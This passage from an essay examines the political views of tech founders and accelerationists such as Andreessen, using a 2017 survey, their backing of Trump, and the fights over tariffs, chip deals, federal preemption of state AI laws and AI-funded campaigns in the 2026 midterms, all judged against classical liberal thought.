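The best survey of the people around Andreessen dates from five years before e/acc began. For *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (2018), Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra took the names of founders and chief executives from Crunchbase, a database of technology companies. In February 2017 they approached 4,245 people, of whom 691 (16 per cent) responded. They analysed the 603 who were US citizens or residents and compared them with 1,152 political donors and 1,636 members of the public.

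Most founders were Democrats, and only 9 per cent had supported Trump in 2016. Most favoured free trade agreements (87 per cent), higher taxes on incomes above $1 million (83 per cent) and universal healthcare even if it raised taxes (82 per cent). On regulation, however, they resembled Republican donors. Eighty-two per cent wanted the government to make it easier to fire workers, 74 per cent wanted unions to have less influence, and 70 per cent opposed regulating Uber like a taxi company. Given four combinations of policies, 60 per cent of founders chose light regulation together with taxes on the wealthy to pay for social programmes, compared with 35 per cent of Democratic donors and 21 per cent of Republican donors.

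To test whether founders oppose regulation only because it costs them money, the researchers asked half the respondents whether Uber may fairly charge more when demand is high, and the other half whether florists may do so on a holiday. Among founders, 93 per cent approved of Uber's higher prices and 96 per cent approved of the florists', while most Democrats and Republicans in the general public thought the florists unfair. A higher price for roses leads people who care less about roses to buy something else, just as a higher price for tin in Hayek's essay leads people to use less tin. The founders seem to accept that reasoning even when their own industry gains nothing from it.

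Only 24 per cent of the founders wanted to live in a society where the government provides nothing but defence and police, compared with 44 per cent of Democrats and 63 per cent of Republicans in the general public. Few founders, then, were strict libertarians. But the question is a poor test of classical liberalism, because Adam Smith wanted public works and Hayek accepted a minimum income, so both would also have had to say no. The founders were further from Hayek on taxes, because he objected to taxing the rich at a higher rate than everyone else.

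Gregory Ferenstein, the journalist among the three researchers, put the difference more sharply in 2016, when he said that Silicon Valley's ideology is "pro-market, but it is not pro-liberty" (quoted in American Affairs' *Rewriting the Californian Ideology*). He thought its leaders were collectivists who want to free individuals so that they can contribute to society. At a Brookings (2016) event, he said people mistake these leaders for libertarians because they are so pro-market. If a foreign engineer applies to immigrate with her retired father, someone who cares about progress has a good reason to admit the engineer. A liberal also has a reason to admit her father, because the presumption of liberty applies even to people who invent nothing.

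American Affairs reports two other answers that are closer to accelerationism. Founders were almost twice as likely as the public to believe that every change eventually turns out well. They were also almost three times as likely to think that citizens, companies and government have no built-in conflict with one another, whereas Madison designed a constitution on the assumption that they do.

The researchers surveyed founders in general, not declared accelerationists, and did not ask about acceleration. The survey also can't show how much the founders valued courts or limits on presidential power.

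### Backing Trump in 2024

Discussing the results in Crooked Timber's *Silicon Valley Liberal-tarians*, Neil Malhotra, another of the researchers, used Hirschman's terms to ask whether technology leaders would try to change the Democratic Party from within or leave it. Andreessen, who had supported Hillary Clinton in 2016, left, and in July 2024 he and his partner Ben Horowitz explained their support for Trump in a podcast that lasted an hour and a half, according to Tech Policy Press. Not everyone in their industry followed. *Silicon Valley is at war with itself over Kamala Harris vs. Trump* (Mathews, 2024) describes investors fighting each other in public and spending millions on both sides.

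A few weeks earlier, a16z had published an agenda for "Little Tech", its name for start-ups. The Foundation for American Innovation attributes this to the same self-interest found in any other industry. Noahpinion's *Understanding the new Tech Right* points to President Biden's proposed tax on unrealised capital gains, which could have taxed very rich founders on gains in shares they had not sold. A founder could support higher income tax, as most did in 2017, and still oppose this tax.

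Andreessen also gave reasons that a classical liberal would take seriously. In December 2024 he spoke to The Free Press, a publication in which he had been a small early investor. He said Biden officials had told him that a few large companies would run AI under close government control, and that funding start-ups was pointless. If his account of this private conversation is accurate, the officials were describing the kind of protected cartel that Smith and Hayek both opposed. Andreessen also accused the government of pressing technology companies to censor their users.

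But Trump had tried to stay in office after losing the 2020 election, and a liberal who relies on elections to restrain rulers would weigh that heavily. He was also promising tariffs on almost all imports. Cato and the foundation that publishes *Reason* are charities, so the law bars them from endorsing candidates. The Libertarian Party could endorse him, but many delegates booed Trump when he asked its convention for support in May 2024.

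After the election, *The Washington Post* reported that Andreessen was recruiting people for the new administration. In an interview with the Hoover Institution, he also discussed the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting office that Musk led. Cato sent DOGE a long list of programmes to cut. Shrinking the government is a libertarian aim, but the Constitution gives Congress control of spending. When the executive cancels spending that Congress has approved, it weakens one of Madison's checks, even if the spending was wasteful.

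### Tariffs, chips and defence contracts

In 2024 Henry Farrell observed in American Affairs that many disenchanted technology investors were willing to embrace pro-tariff politics. When Trump announced his tariffs in April 2025, Musk broke with the policy and said he hoped for no tariffs between America and Europe. Almost all libertarian institutions opposed the tariffs, and Ilya Somin, a law professor affiliated with Cato, helped bring one of the lawsuits against them. Within days of the announcement, the administration exempted computers and many chips, which spared AI companies some of the cost. Hayek would have disliked this kind of discretion. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind most of the tariffs did not authorise them.

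In August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10 per cent in the chipmaker Intel in exchange for $8.9 billion, most of it in subsidies that Intel had already been promised. The administration argued that taxpayers should get something for their money and that the country needs its own chip factories. Scott Lincicome, a trade economist at Cato, attacked the deal, arguing that a government that owns part of Intel and also regulates its rivals has a financial reason to favour Intel. Andreessen names statism as an enemy in his manifesto, and the Intel deal was a plainer case of it than most AI safety rules. He did not make the decision, though, and his donations to Trump do not show that he agreed with it.

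The same month, the administration agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell certain AI chips to China in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the arrangement looked legally doubtful even to people who wanted the sales. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had become Trump's adviser on AI, defended selling chips to China on the grounds that it would make Chinese companies depend on American technology. Others wanted strict export controls to keep China behind. Both sides appealed to the rivalry with China, so that rivalry alone isn't enough to decide whether the government should allow more trade or less.

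a16z also profits from government more directly. In 2024 it raised $600 million for "American Dynamism", its fund for companies that serve the national interest, and it has invested in the weapons maker Anduril. Liberals have no general objection to this. Smith thought defence mattered more than opulence, and even supported a law that reserved much of Britain's trade for British ships because it trained sailors for the navy. But a company that sells mainly to the government earns more when the government grows.

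Surveillance contracts worry liberals more than weapons contracts do. Washington Examiner's *Tech shifts right, somewhat, but minus the Old Guard's views on trade* notes that Palantir, the data company Peter Thiel co-founded, faced criticism for its alleged part in deportations during Trump's first term. In the 2017 survey, 56 per cent of founders wanted more immigration. Neither Thiel nor Palantir speaks for e/acc.

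### Should Washington override state AI laws?

In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the provision in July by 99 votes to 1. *CHT's Response to President Trump's Executive Order on State AI Preemption*, from the Center for Humane Technology, treats the Senate vote as a sign that the public opposes blocking state AI laws.

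Trump then acted without Congress. In his order of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), he told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Secretary had to list "onerous" state laws, and states on the list would lose access to some federal broadband money. Other agencies had to consider withholding grants from states that would not agree to stop enforcing such laws. Trump also asked for a bill to override state AI laws, except those on child safety and the states' own use of AI.

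Many free-market institutions approved of the order. The Cato Institute called it "a positive step" because AI crosses state lines and a patchwork of rules could disrupt it. R Street Institute's *Trump AI Executive Order Targets State Regulatory Overreach To Protect National Markets* agreed and stressed the burden on small companies. Suppose a lawyer charges $20,000 to check a product against one state's AI law. Checking it against fifty different laws would cost $1 million, which could ruin a start-up but would have little effect on Google. This argument is stronger against laws that cover every business using AI than against California's 2025 safety law, which puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

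The argument that federal override of state laws protects free trade has a long history. The framers gave Congress power over commerce between the states partly because states had been taxing one another's goods. Courts infer from this power that a state may not favour its own businesses over those from other states. The Institute for Law & AI says a law burdening only out-of-state developers would probably be unconstitutional, but it expects the main state safety laws to survive such a challenge because they treat local and outside companies alike.

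Other supporters of markets were more wary. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Trump’s AI order* favours limited override of state laws but calls the order a "federalization gamble" and warns that federal rules could turn out worse than the state laws they replace. The conservative Daily Signal's *Trump’s Executive Order on AI Might Be a Bridge Too Far* argues that the order could respect or violate federalism, depending on which laws the task force challenges. Reason (2025) reported that Neil Chilson of the pro-market Abundance Institute thought the order legally sounder than a leaked draft, while the progressive Center for Democracy and Technology called it "largely toothless" because a president can't override state law alone.

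The method is harder for a liberal to defend than the aim. The Harvard Law Review describes an attempt to achieve national uniformity through lawsuits, policy statements and funding pressure instead of legislation. Lawfare notes that the order did not formally override any state law. A statute that set one rule for the whole country would at least be a general law, passed by legislators voters can remove. The order instead lets an official decide which state laws are "onerous", a word it does not define, and lets agencies withhold money from the states that passed them.

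Verdon thought America learned faster during Covid because its states tried different policies, and that argument also counts against overriding state AI laws. An accelerationist could reply that AI laws are not separate experiments. A developer usually trains one model for the whole country, so the strictest state may set the rules for people who cannot vote there. This is a good reason for a national law on how companies train models, but a weaker reason to override a state's rules on how local employers or landlords use them.

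The order's main justification is that America is "in a race with adversaries for supremacy". Andreessen argued in 2023 that the greatest risk of AI was that China would come to dominate it, and that the West should therefore develop it as fast as possible. He has a point, because the Chinese government has used AI to watch and control its citizens. But officials can use a race to justify subsidies, stakes in companies and secrecy as easily as deregulation. A country that puts winning first has adopted a single national goal, which Hayek thought suited an army better than a free society. To justify overriding a particular law, someone would have to show that it slows American companies enough to matter, and a rule that makes a large developer publish its safety plan probably does not.

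Congress returned to the subject in June 2026, when the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan proposed a bill that would override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's objection that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. For a liberal, the bill was still an improvement on the order, because Congress would make the decision and would have to defend it again when the three years ended. The dispute continued in late November, when Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported that the privacy group EPIC had contested every federal attempt to override state AI laws since the order.

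### The 2026 midterms

Andreessen and Horowitz each gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a network of campaign groups that wants light regulation and one national rulebook for AI. The network opened in August 2025 with about $100 million. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the aim of such groups as blocking state rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them. A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has large backing from Anthropic. AI groups on both sides spent $79 million on races for 68 seats in Congress (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

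The biggest fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost, as Leading the Future wanted, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

The November results were worse for the AI groups. Leading the Future's groups spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, but she lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) had already reported in October that the AI groups were changing tactics because of a backlash in both parties. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that month that AI money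 in politics was clearly not working.

White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side backed by AI and cryptocurrency groups lost nine of the first twelve competitive races decided. About two-thirds of the $250 million came from the cryptocurrency industry, in which a16z is also a large investor. White's later article, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, explains why the groups can still advertise high success rates. The main cryptocurrency network won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

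The results don't prove that voters rejected acceleration. Democrats won control of Congress that day, and Stan cites a *Fortune* tally showing that most Republicans in the closest races lost, whichever AI network had supported them. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) thinks anger over data centres helped the Democrats, but people can oppose a data centre because of noise or electricity bills without having any view on AI safety. A liberal might side with a landowner who wants to build a data centre, unless it harms the neighbours.

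Libertarians generally defend the right to spend money on campaigns. Cato supported the winning side in *Citizens United*, the 2010 Supreme Court case that let companies and unions spend without limit on independent political advertising. Madison would have expected rich factions to seek favourable laws and hoped that rival factions would stop them. In New York, a rival outspent Leading the Future, but the rival's candidate still lost. Rivalry between factions is an even weaker check when only one side of a question has rich supporters, which is often true of rules that protect the public from a small harm.

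In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the election but thinks it could lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight. Leading the Future may therefore get a national rulebook, but from a Congress it spent millions trying to keep from being elected. If that rulebook overrides state laws, a company that dislikes it will no longer be able to move to a state with lighter rules.
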